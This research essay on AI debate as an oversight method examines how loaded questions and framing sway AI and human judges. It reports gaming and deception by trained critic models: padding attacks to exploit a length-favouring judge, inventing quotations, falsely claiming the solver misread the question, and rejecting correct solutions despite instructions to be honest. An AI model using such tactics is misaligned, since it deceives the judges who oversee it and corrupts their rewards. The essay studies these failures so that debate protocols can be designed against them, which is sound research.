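In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no word limit, critics' attacks grew longer and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, and accuracy collapsed. Limiting critics to 50, 100 or 150 words stopped the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge by default unless something restrains them, but concede that a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates may have had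 a similar weakness, since verbosity had the largest estimated effect there.

With the limits in place, many objections were sound. In one transcript, a solver claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression, but had calculated it from a number that the variables could never produce. The critic explained this false assumption in under 100 words. The judge confirmed the error by working through the algebra and gave the critic the win.

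Other critics quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. This is close to a fight over framing. It rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but it sometimes won a few, and those still counted as reward. By the end of training, critics rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even when instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions.

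Critics behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. The claim about misreading is an attempt at framing control, because a judge that believes it will no longer assess the solution as an answer to the original question.

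Giving the solver a chance to reply made this judge more reliable. In one such debate, the critic named no error but told the judge to look carefully at a calculation that was correct. The solver defended the calculation, and the judge sided with the solver. The judge appeared to concentrate on the mathematics, but solvers also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations in their replies, so some of the improvement could have come from solvers matching the critic's tactics.

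In the main experiment, the judge read a solution and an attack, then voted. The solver never got to reply, and nobody asked it a question it could refuse, so an evasion penalty could not appear.

A concurrent experiment with a similar design went less well. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In the version with replies, the critic sometimes first agreed with a solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

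Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the other team's model could already solve most of its problems and its judge could already mark most of them correctly, so a critic had few real errors to learn from. They think this is why the other team held its model back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and their model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

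This may be part of the explanation, but Kenton and colleagues' critics also took over when they had no word limit, so hard problems alone evidently don't prevent this. The word limit may have mattered as much as the difficulty, and only an experiment that varied one without the other could separate their effects.

They also found that when they rewarded correct answers directly, the model earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised. The difference was smaller when they used the judge's votes as the reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If loaded questions worked on an AI judge, a model that learned to use them in one debate could therefore probably use them in many others.

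Being able to tell whether solutions were correct also didn't make a critic persuasive. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on this task, and it learned reasonably well. They rewarded another for leading the judge to the right verdict, but it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. An honest debater who rightly rejects a premise could have the same difficulty persuading a judge.

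### Checking an answer inside someone else's frame

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks more closely at how AI judges respond to objections. The study paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge, without training either, and gave them programming problems or ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The critic was free to agree with the proposed answer. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer with no critic present.

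The table reports gains in macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
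| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, where the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, we can't tell which condition matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. The first gain also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Still, differences in checking may help explain why debate helped AI judges less consistently than people in Carro and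 colleagues' experiment.

One debate in the fourth pair shows how a judge can ignore a good objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed the right answer for zero because of a special rule, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A judge that leaves an objection unchecked and a judge that accepts a debater's frame make the same kind of mistake. Both reason from a debater's words without returning to the problem. A judge that only summarises the debate learns that the critic alleges a bug and the proposer denies it, but not whether the bug exists. A judge that accepts a frame may check many points, but only those the frame makes relevant. This second case is harder to notice because the judge's explanation includes real checking.

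The researchers call the second pattern frame inheritance. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed the answer was four copies of the input grid, two of them flipped. In consultancy, the judge checked the rows the proposer had pointed to, found they fitted this pattern and accepted the answer, although 165 cells were wrong. One of the example grids contradicted the pattern, but the judge never tested the pattern on it.

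In a debate about the same puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies of the input and then dropped the point. The judge returned to it anyway, found that each of the five examples contained the input only once, and rejected the answer. The critic's objection helped by giving the judge something to check outside the proposer's frame.

Frame inheritance appeared in 89–100% of cases where judges accepted a wrong puzzle answer. On programming problems, the two weakest judges more often just repeated a debater's claims. A single AI reviewer assigned these labels and no person checked a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The proposers were also defending answers they had chosen themselves, so the figures show how easily a judge adopts a frame, but not how well a deliberately misleading one would work.

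Critics also accepted the proposer's frame in 85–100% of the reviewed cases where they endorsed a wrong answer. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't guarantee the judge a second frame. Druckman's mixed groups resisted framing because some members had started from the other description, whereas these critics started by reading the proposer's description.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the effect of making a judge think before it sees an answer. A model answered grade-school mathematics questions, judged its own answers and trained on those judgments. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning when it answered, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

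The judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself. But when Zhou showed it a wrong answer and told it to solve the problem and compare, it still accepted the wrong answer 71.9% of the time. When it had to commit to its own answer first, that rate fell to 1.2%, even with the other answer in view. So the judge could catch these errors, but the answer it was shown influenced its calculation.

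Having the judge commit to an answer first requires a judge who can solve the problem, and people need debate most when the judge can't. It also doesn't help when the question itself has a false premise. A judge who works out independently which of two imaginary data leaks is worse has already accepted that both exist.

### Does different wording change the verdict?

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges from six providers gave the same verdict when the same task was worded differently. For example, one version of the instructions read "Is this statement factually correct?" and another read "Is the following statement accurate?" The 880 items covered factual accuracy, the coherence of summaries, the relevance of passages and the choice between two responses.

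AI judges sometimes give different answers to the same input, so the researchers gave each judge both versions of the instructions twice. They then took each judge's agreement with itself across different wordings and subtracted its agreement across repeats of the same wording. Without this step, they would have mistaken random variation for sensitivity to wording.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Debate judges usually make a choice instead of giving a rating, which should make them less sensitive to rewording. But a judge with high average accuracy can still change its verdict on individual cases, and in a debate each case produces its own reward.

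This experiment varied the developer's instructions, which a debater can't change. It also measured how often verdicts changed, not whether they changed in a direction a debater could predict. A debater needs predictable changes, though training could find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts a wrong answer half the time on average, and that this rate varies with the debater's wording by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of ten wordings would then gain about 15 points on average, which is more than one of the judge's eight votes (12.5 points).

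In experiments where models answer questions, the wording shifts their answers in predictable ways. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) asked models to make simple comparisons of quantities, where the right answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording pushed them towards particular errors. *DeFrame* (2026) found that models showed substantially different amounts of social bias depending on whether a question was worded positively or negatively.

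*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on 23 combinations of political topic and country. The prompts used either one side's vocabulary or a premise that favoured that side, and the models' answers moved towards it. Three AI models scored the answers separately. All 60 estimates of the effect, one for each combination of model, kind of prompt and scorer, were positive and statistically significant.

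*FramingQA* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to a judge's position. It tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, keeping the facts the same but slanting the question, putting a slanted premise before a neutral question, or doing both. The version with a slanted premise and a neutral question resembles a debate, where the judge gets a neutral question from the developer and a slanted description from a debater. Models that scored well on each version separately didn't always give consistent answers across versions.

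A judge has some protection that these models lacked. A model answering a single user may adopt the user's terms to be agreeable, whereas a judge reads two sides with opposing terms and has no reason to please either. But if the critic adopts the proposer's terms, the judge reads only one set and loses most of this protection.

### How AI judges treat a rejected premise

An AI judge can be too quick to believe that a question is flawed. In the baseline runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the model sometimes declared a problem flawed and received high reward despite giving wrong answers. The model's prompt stated that all the questions were solvable, so the judge was rewarding false premise rejections, the opposite of an evasion penalty. But the model used several tricks at once, and the team gives no separate figure for this one, so it may not have won many votes by itself.

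With a critic present, the model only occasionally declared problems flawed. For these problems that is an improvement, because a critic can answer a false rejection by showing that the question has an answer. But if every question is sound, training can only teach a model that rejecting a question is a mistake. A model that never rejected a question would do no worse in this experiment, but it might accept the premise of a loaded question in real use.

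Bellibatlu and colleagues took their factual items from an existing test but excluded badly posed questions where the only defensible response was to refuse. This made scoring easier, but their results therefore can't show whether AI judges penalize a correct refusal.

A judge's instructions can also make it more or less suspicious of a denial. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warned judges who were evaluating code that a proposer has "a strong incentive to deny bugs even when they exist". Kenton and colleagues instead warned their judge that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. In the software debate, the first warning would make the judge doubt the honest debater's "There are no leaks", and the second would make it doubt that the leaks exist.

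The first set of instructions also told the judge to trace the code for itself, and to reject a program only after finding an input on which it fails. If the judge follows them, these instructions should protect a debater who truthfully denies that a program fails. In one debate, though, the proposer and critic both correctly said a program worked, and the judge invented a failure to justify rejecting it. The line of code it blamed could never run under the conditions it described.

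The weakest judge in that experiment reacted to further argument the opposite way. After another round from both sides, it switched 104 of 988 verdicts from rejecting the answer to accepting it, and only 28 the other way, but its error rate barely changed. It seems to have become more willing to believe the proposer without getting better at recognising when the proposer was right. A judge like this might let honest debaters reject loaded questions, but it would also let dishonest ones dodge fair questions.

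These training runs provide limited evidence about framing because they used mathematics problems with checkable answers. The judge always had to decide whether one final answer was correct, and neither debater could change that question. Debaters have more to gain by choosing the terms when the question is less fixed. For example, whether a software change is "safe to install" depends on which risks count and how much. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such tasks, which they leave to future work.

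Researchers could still test false premises with checkable mathematics by adapting Rogers and Norton's method. A critic might ask a solver for the largest of an equation's three real solutions when the equation has only one, and the researchers could compare how often the judge votes for each kind of reply. Equations with three real solutions would serve as the control.

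## Which rules could protect a debater who rejects a false premise?

In the software debate, "There are no leaks" helps the honest debater only if the manager believes it. A rule could help by requiring someone to settle whether the leaks exist before the question about them counts against anybody. American courts have such a rule, and developers could adapt it. They could also change who opens the debate, what the judge sees, which answers are available or how many people judge. The evidence for most of these changes is indirect.

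### How courts handle loaded questions

Suppose a lawyer asks a witness, "When did you stop cheating on your taxes?", and nobody has offered evidence of any cheating. The opposing lawyer can object that the question assumes facts not in evidence. If the judge upholds the objection, the witness doesn't answer, and the questioner has to establish the cheating first or ask something else. The judge can also allow a question on condition that the proof comes later.

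In a jury trial, the judge rules on whether a question is allowed, and the jury gives the verdict. To allow a question about whether a witness cheated on taxes, the judge only needs to decide whether there is evidence of cheating, which requires no knowledge of tax. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), a prosecutor asked character witnesses whether they had heard about the defendant's 1920 arrest for receiving stolen goods. The trial judge had checked, out of the jury's hearing, that the arrest had happened, and the Supreme Court praised this precaution.

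Michael and colleagues suggest studying litigation to see where adversarial argument finds the truth and where it fails. AI debate lacks several of the protections that courts have. A witness can stay silent while a lawyer objects to a question, but a debater has to raise its own objections and may look evasive. Lawyers need a good-faith basis for what they suggest in a question and can face professional discipline, while a trained debater risks only its reward. Courts also have documents and sworn testimony, while a debate may contain little besides the debaters' claims. The neutral question-definer in OpenAI's human debates came closest to a trial judge, but ruled only on what the original question meant.

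### Settling the premise first

The rules could let a debater formally challenge a question's premise. For example, if the opponent asks which of two leaks is worse, the honest debater can challenge the premise that there are two. The opponent must then point to something checkable, such as a line of code, or to something the honest debater has already admitted. An arbiter, perhaps a separate AI model, decides only whether this evidence supports the premise. If it doesn't, the software deletes the question and the reply before the judge reads the transcript.

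This mainly prevents an evasion penalty. It also limits framing control, because the judge never reads the words "this change's two data leaks". A court can't do this as thoroughly, since jurors have usually heard the question before the trial judge tells them to ignore it.

The opponent's assertions can't count as support, because the opponent could then meet every challenge by repeating that the leaks exist. Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge a similar rule for mathematics. The judge had to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the solver might cite results that don't exist.

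A dishonest debater could abuse the rule by challenging true premises, either to stall or to get fair questions deleted. A stake would discourage this. Suppose the loser of a challenge pays the winner k, and a debater who wrongly challenges a question must then answer it, at a cost of v. If the arbiter is right with probability a, a false challenge costs av + (2a − 1)k on average. That is more than the cost of simply answering when

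k > v(1 − a) / (2a − 1).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dishonest debater would lose two of the judge's eight votes by answering, so v is 0.25. If the arbiter is right 80% of the time, the stake has to exceed 0.083, which is less than one vote. If the arbiter is right 60% of the time, the stake has to exceed 0.5, or four votes. An honest debater would then lose at least half of the maximum reward after one bad ruling, so the rule needs a fairly reliable arbiter.

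The burden of proof can also be too heavy. A real leak might arise from how several files interact, and an honest questioner may be unable to show that in a few lines. The arbiter would then delete a fair question, and the dishonest debater would not have to answer it.

### Answering the corrected question

Another rule would require a debater who rejects a question to answer a corrected version of it. After saying that there are no leaks, the honest debater would also have to answer "Does this change send customer data off the server?" This would make rejecting a premise less useful as a way to evade questions, because a liar would have to commit to a specific claim that the opponent can attack.

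It is hard to decide who should write the corrected question, because an opponent can keep the false premise and the debater can choose an easier question. It is safer to turn the disputed premise itself into a question, such as "Are there two data leaks in this change?" An AI model could do this without knowing the answer. If the new question contains another disputed premise, the step has to be repeated.

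Some indirect evidence supports this rule. People in the experiments on refusals distrusted speakers who withheld information, and a debater who answers the corrected question withholds less. But the voters in Clementson's study mostly gave a politician no credit for refuting a false accusation, so an extra sentence of denial may not help unless the judge can check it.

### Openings, order and what the judge can see

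Even when both debaters write their openings at the same time, the judge has to read one first. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had debaters write each round at the same time, then presented every debate with the arguments in both orders, producing 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements. A developer who averages the verdicts from both orders cancels any advantage from position, but needs twice as many verdicts.

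Neither measure stops a debater from ending with a loaded question that the opponent has no chance to answer. Banning new questions in the last round would help, but someone would have to decide whether an accusation such as "They never told you which leak is worse" counts as a new question.

There is better evidence for keeping the question on screen, which helped many more of Rogers and Norton's viewers identify a question the speaker had dodged. But the debate designer must choose which question to show. Showing "Is this change safe to install?" throughout would remind the manager to judge the change's safety rather than rank leaks, while showing "Which of this change's two data leaks is worse?" next to the honest debater's reply would emphasize that the reply names neither leak. The designer should therefore keep the main question on screen and show an opponent's question only if its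 premise has survived a challenge.

Reminding the judge of the main question may not be enough, because the AI judges that adopted a proposer's frame in the puzzle experiments could see the puzzle throughout.

### Checklists for the judge

Before deciding whether a reply was evasive, the judge could fill in a checklist recording what each question takes for granted and where, if anywhere, the debaters established it. Unlike a premise challenge, this needs no arbiter and doesn't interrupt the debate.

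Giving the judge general advice is probably less useful than giving it a specific task. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to be objective, ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the solver's original answer was correct. These instructions are sensible, but a judge that has accepted a false premise can believe it is following all of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a programming example of a more demanding check. Without a critic, an AI judge traced a faulty program on three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no errors and accepted it. After a critic argued that the program's method was wrong, the judge worked through the argument, made up a new input that neither debater had tried, and correctly rejected the program. It would be useful to instruct judges to look for a case in which the premise would fail, because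 rereading the examples a debater has chosen can keep the judge within that debater's frame.

Debaters would eventually learn to satisfy the checklist. If judges excuse a rejection that comes with a reason, a dishonest debater will give a reason for every rejection. In the detective debates, the judges who identified a manipulative speaker were also no better at picking the culprit. A checklist is therefore more likely to work if it requires judges to recheck the evidence rather than assess how a debater behaved.

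### Letting debaters change the answers

When the main question itself contains the false premise, the honest debater needs an answer that neither side was assigned. The judge in the debate about the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor could not choose such an answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of debate in which debaters choose which position to defend. This saves an honest debater from arguing for a wrong answer when the other is right, but it doesn't help when both are wrong. Adding a standard third answer, "The question rests on a false premise", would help in that case.

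Michael and colleagues propose a more flexible approach for systems that answer real users. Debaters might gather information from the judge before committing to an answer, because the right way to repair a flawed question depends on why the user asked it. For instance, the manager could explain that "safe" means safe for customers' data, not free of every bug.

A debater could abuse this freedom by asking the judge questions that suggest a favourable frame, or by restating its answer so vaguely that it can't be wrong. Carro and colleagues fixed each debater's line of argument to prevent the two positions from merging in this way. A third answer is safer than free rewriting, but it encourages debaters to claim falsely that the question is flawed, as some models in Kenton and colleagues' training runs already did. Developers would have to include some training questions with known false premises,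 so that the third answer is sometimes right and they can measure how often debaters misuse it.

### Can prover-estimator debate help?

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules more radically, because one debater never has to answer a question in words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain mistakes that nobody can find. They corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026. The corrected protocol works as follows.

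The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. She then says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers to these subclaims.

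The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, works out what it implies about the original claim, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. If Alice correctly said whether Bob's probability was too high or too low, she gains on average and Bob loses the same amount. Alice then chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover who catches a lying estimator at the end recovers all her earlier losses.

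Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing again, he is off by about 0.01. Bob loses very little, although he never finds the mistake. In the older debates, he would have had to say "There is a mistake somewhere", which sounds evasive. Here he can express the same uncertainty as a number without being penalized.

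In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an honest prover can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when there are small errors in the subclaims. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those findings would have to be wrong to remove the majority. When no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose, but an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover on average. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe this as giving up usefulness rather than safety.

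But Bob can use his probabilities only to dispute whether Alice's subclaims are true, not whether she chose the right ones. In the theory this does no harm, because a fixed rule, known to everyone, determines what the subclaims imply, and the proof assumes that this rule is right. In practice, a person may have to judge what they imply. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account of the earlier version, for example, the judge decides whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one.

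Suppose a dishonest Alice says that the software change leaks data, and Bob correctly gives this a probability of 5%. Alice says that 5% is too low and offers two subclaims, that the change writes customer data to a file and that the file isn't encrypted. Both are true, so Bob gives each 99%. Together they don't show that anything leaks, because the file never leaves the server. But a manager who thinks they do will take Bob's answers to imply a leak with a probability of about 98%. Alice then gains 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, multiplied by the weight for that round.

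Bob can't escape by denying a true subclaim. If he says there is only a 5% chance that the file isn't encrypted, his numbers look consistent, but Alice chooses that subclaim next. The judge confirms it, and Bob loses 0.95 in a round that carries more weight. Alice has controlled the framing without saying anything false, and Bob needs a way to say that the subclaims don't settle the question. Li and colleagues' objection to delicate divisions only partly meets this need, because it doesn't cover cases where the judge misunderstands what the subclaims prove.

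Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people systematically underestimate claims that sound negative, Alice can write and pick subclaims that exploit this, and Bob loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that biased judgments can make the underlying procedure unsafe whether or not debate speeds it up correctly, and called this a big issue.

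The protocol does better with loaded subclaims. If Alice offers "The leak in the log file is the worse one" and "The other leak is the worse one", Bob can reject the premise without refusing to answer, by giving almost all his probability to both being false. He still depends on a judge who understands that both can be false, since a manager who believes in two leaks may think one of them has to be worse. Bob also can't ask Alice anything, so a dishonest estimator can't trap an honest prover with a loaded question. The drawback, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the protocol lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the 2018 proposal.

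### Juries and shared errors

The rules so far leave the verdict to one judge. As Carro and colleagues describe it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. It also predicts that majority voting won't correct errors the jurors share.

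The table compares jurors who err independently with jurors who are all fooled by the same frames, assuming each juror is wrong in 30% of debates.

| How the jurors' errors arise | One juror wrong | Majority of 7 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| The same frame fools everyone in 20% of debates, other errors are independent | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| The same frames fool everyone every time | 30% | 30% | 30% |

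A majority vote can make a good frame more effective. If a loaded question has an independent 60% chance of fooling each juror, it fools a majority of seven jurors 71% of the time and a majority of 25 jurors 85% of the time. If the chance is 40% per juror, it fools a majority of seven only 29% of the time. So a jury protects an honest debater against tricks that fool less than half of people, but it also gives a debater trained against it a strong incentive to find one that fools most people.

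AI jurors may share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten three-judge juries from its five best AI judges. The juries' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55%. If the errors of K judges have a correlation of c, averaging their scores reduces random variation only as much as averaging K / [1 + (K − 1)c] independent judges would. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.75 independent ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's, which would apply to AI jurors.

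Testing jurors one at a time won't reveal the problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* makes the same point about evidence. If several pieces of evidence depend on one hidden assumption, each can have a normal error rate while all of them fail together. The paper's author says no specialist has checked the work, but the central example is easy to verify. UK AISI lists this difficulty among its research problems, since an AI system could make people overconfident by supplying evidence that only appears to come from separate sources. An opponent could support the claim that two leaks exist with three documents that all repeat one mistaken report.

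Carro and colleagues tested whether diversity helps AI juries. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds. The researchers changed both together, so we can't tell which helped.

Discussion could silence the one juror who spots a false premise. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority jurors assigned a true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those assigned a false belief switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, minority jurors gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to one 27.8% of the time. When three copies of a model had to agree, 53.8% of minority jurors changed their answer. Separate votes would preserve a lone juror's objection, and if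 reward depends on the share of votes, the objection would affect the reward even when the majority ignores it.

UK AISI treats the wider problem as designing a mechanism that combines people's judgments through crowds, discussion or help from AI models. Irving's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes giving a debater limited power to overrule the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may replace the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions. A saved copy of Bob decides which questions qualify, so Bob can't change the criteria partway through. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument survives errors on that fraction of questions.

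An honest Bob could use this power against a judge who wrongly accepts that the leaks exist, but a dishonest Bob could also use it against a judge who rightly says they don't. An honest Alice would therefore need several separate ways to prove her point. Developers must also decide which set of questions the fraction applies to. If they use ordinary questions, loaded ones may be so rare that Bob could overrule the judge on all of them.

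### An experiment on both failures

To find out which rules help, researchers first need to measure the two failures separately. They could combine Rogers and Norton's method with a story that only the debaters can read. Suppose the debate is about whether a clerk or a porter stole a ledger. The researchers write one version of the story in which the porter never entered the office that night, and another in which he went in twice for innocent reasons. The clerk is the thief in both versions, and the debater under questioning always accuses him, so the correct verdict never changes.

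The opponent asks, "Which of the porter's two visits to the office was longer?" The question is loaded in the first version and fair in the second.

| Reply from the debater accusing the clerk | If there were no visits | If there were two visits |
|---|---|---|
| "The first, but it lasted only a minute." | False concession | Direct answer |
| "The clerk had debts and the only key." | Dodge of a loaded question | Dodge of a fair question |
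| "The porter never went in. He was at the station." | Justified premise rejection | False denial |

Each reply would include one genuine quotation from the story. Without it, the replies would be identical in both versions, and judges would have no basis for treating them differently. A seventh group would read the debate without the question or reply.

If judges in the seventh group choose the clerk more often than judges who read the false concession, the loaded question has produced framing control. If they choose the clerk more often than judges who read the justified rejection, there is an evasion penalty. The dodges would show whether judges notice a change of subject and whether they treat it more leniently than a correction.

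For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judges, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose correctly. To distinguish 70% from 60%, that is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 354 judges. Seven groups would need 2,478 people, each judging one debate. By comparison, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 20 participants in each of ten groups to detect a medium-sized effect. A comparison between two groups of 20 would reliably detect only a gap of about 40 points.

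Measuring whether judges punish the right speakers is harder. The researchers would need to compare how much a justified rejection and a false denial each lose relative to a direct answer in the same version. Comparing the two only with each other isn't enough, because judges may also trust the debater less when a quotation shows that the porter was in the office. If a false denial loses 10 points and a justified rejection loses nothing, detecting that difference takes 683 judges per group, or 4,781 in total.

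The number of stories also matters. If the effect of a loaded question varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with four stories would have a standard error of at least 7.5 points, however many people took part. Fifty stories would reduce this part of the error to about 2 points. The same applies to AI judges, since a thousand votes from one model on the same debate reveal little about other debates.

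The researchers could then add a rule, such as a premise challenge, and repeat the experiment to check whether the rule protects debaters who reject a false premise without protecting those who deny a true one.
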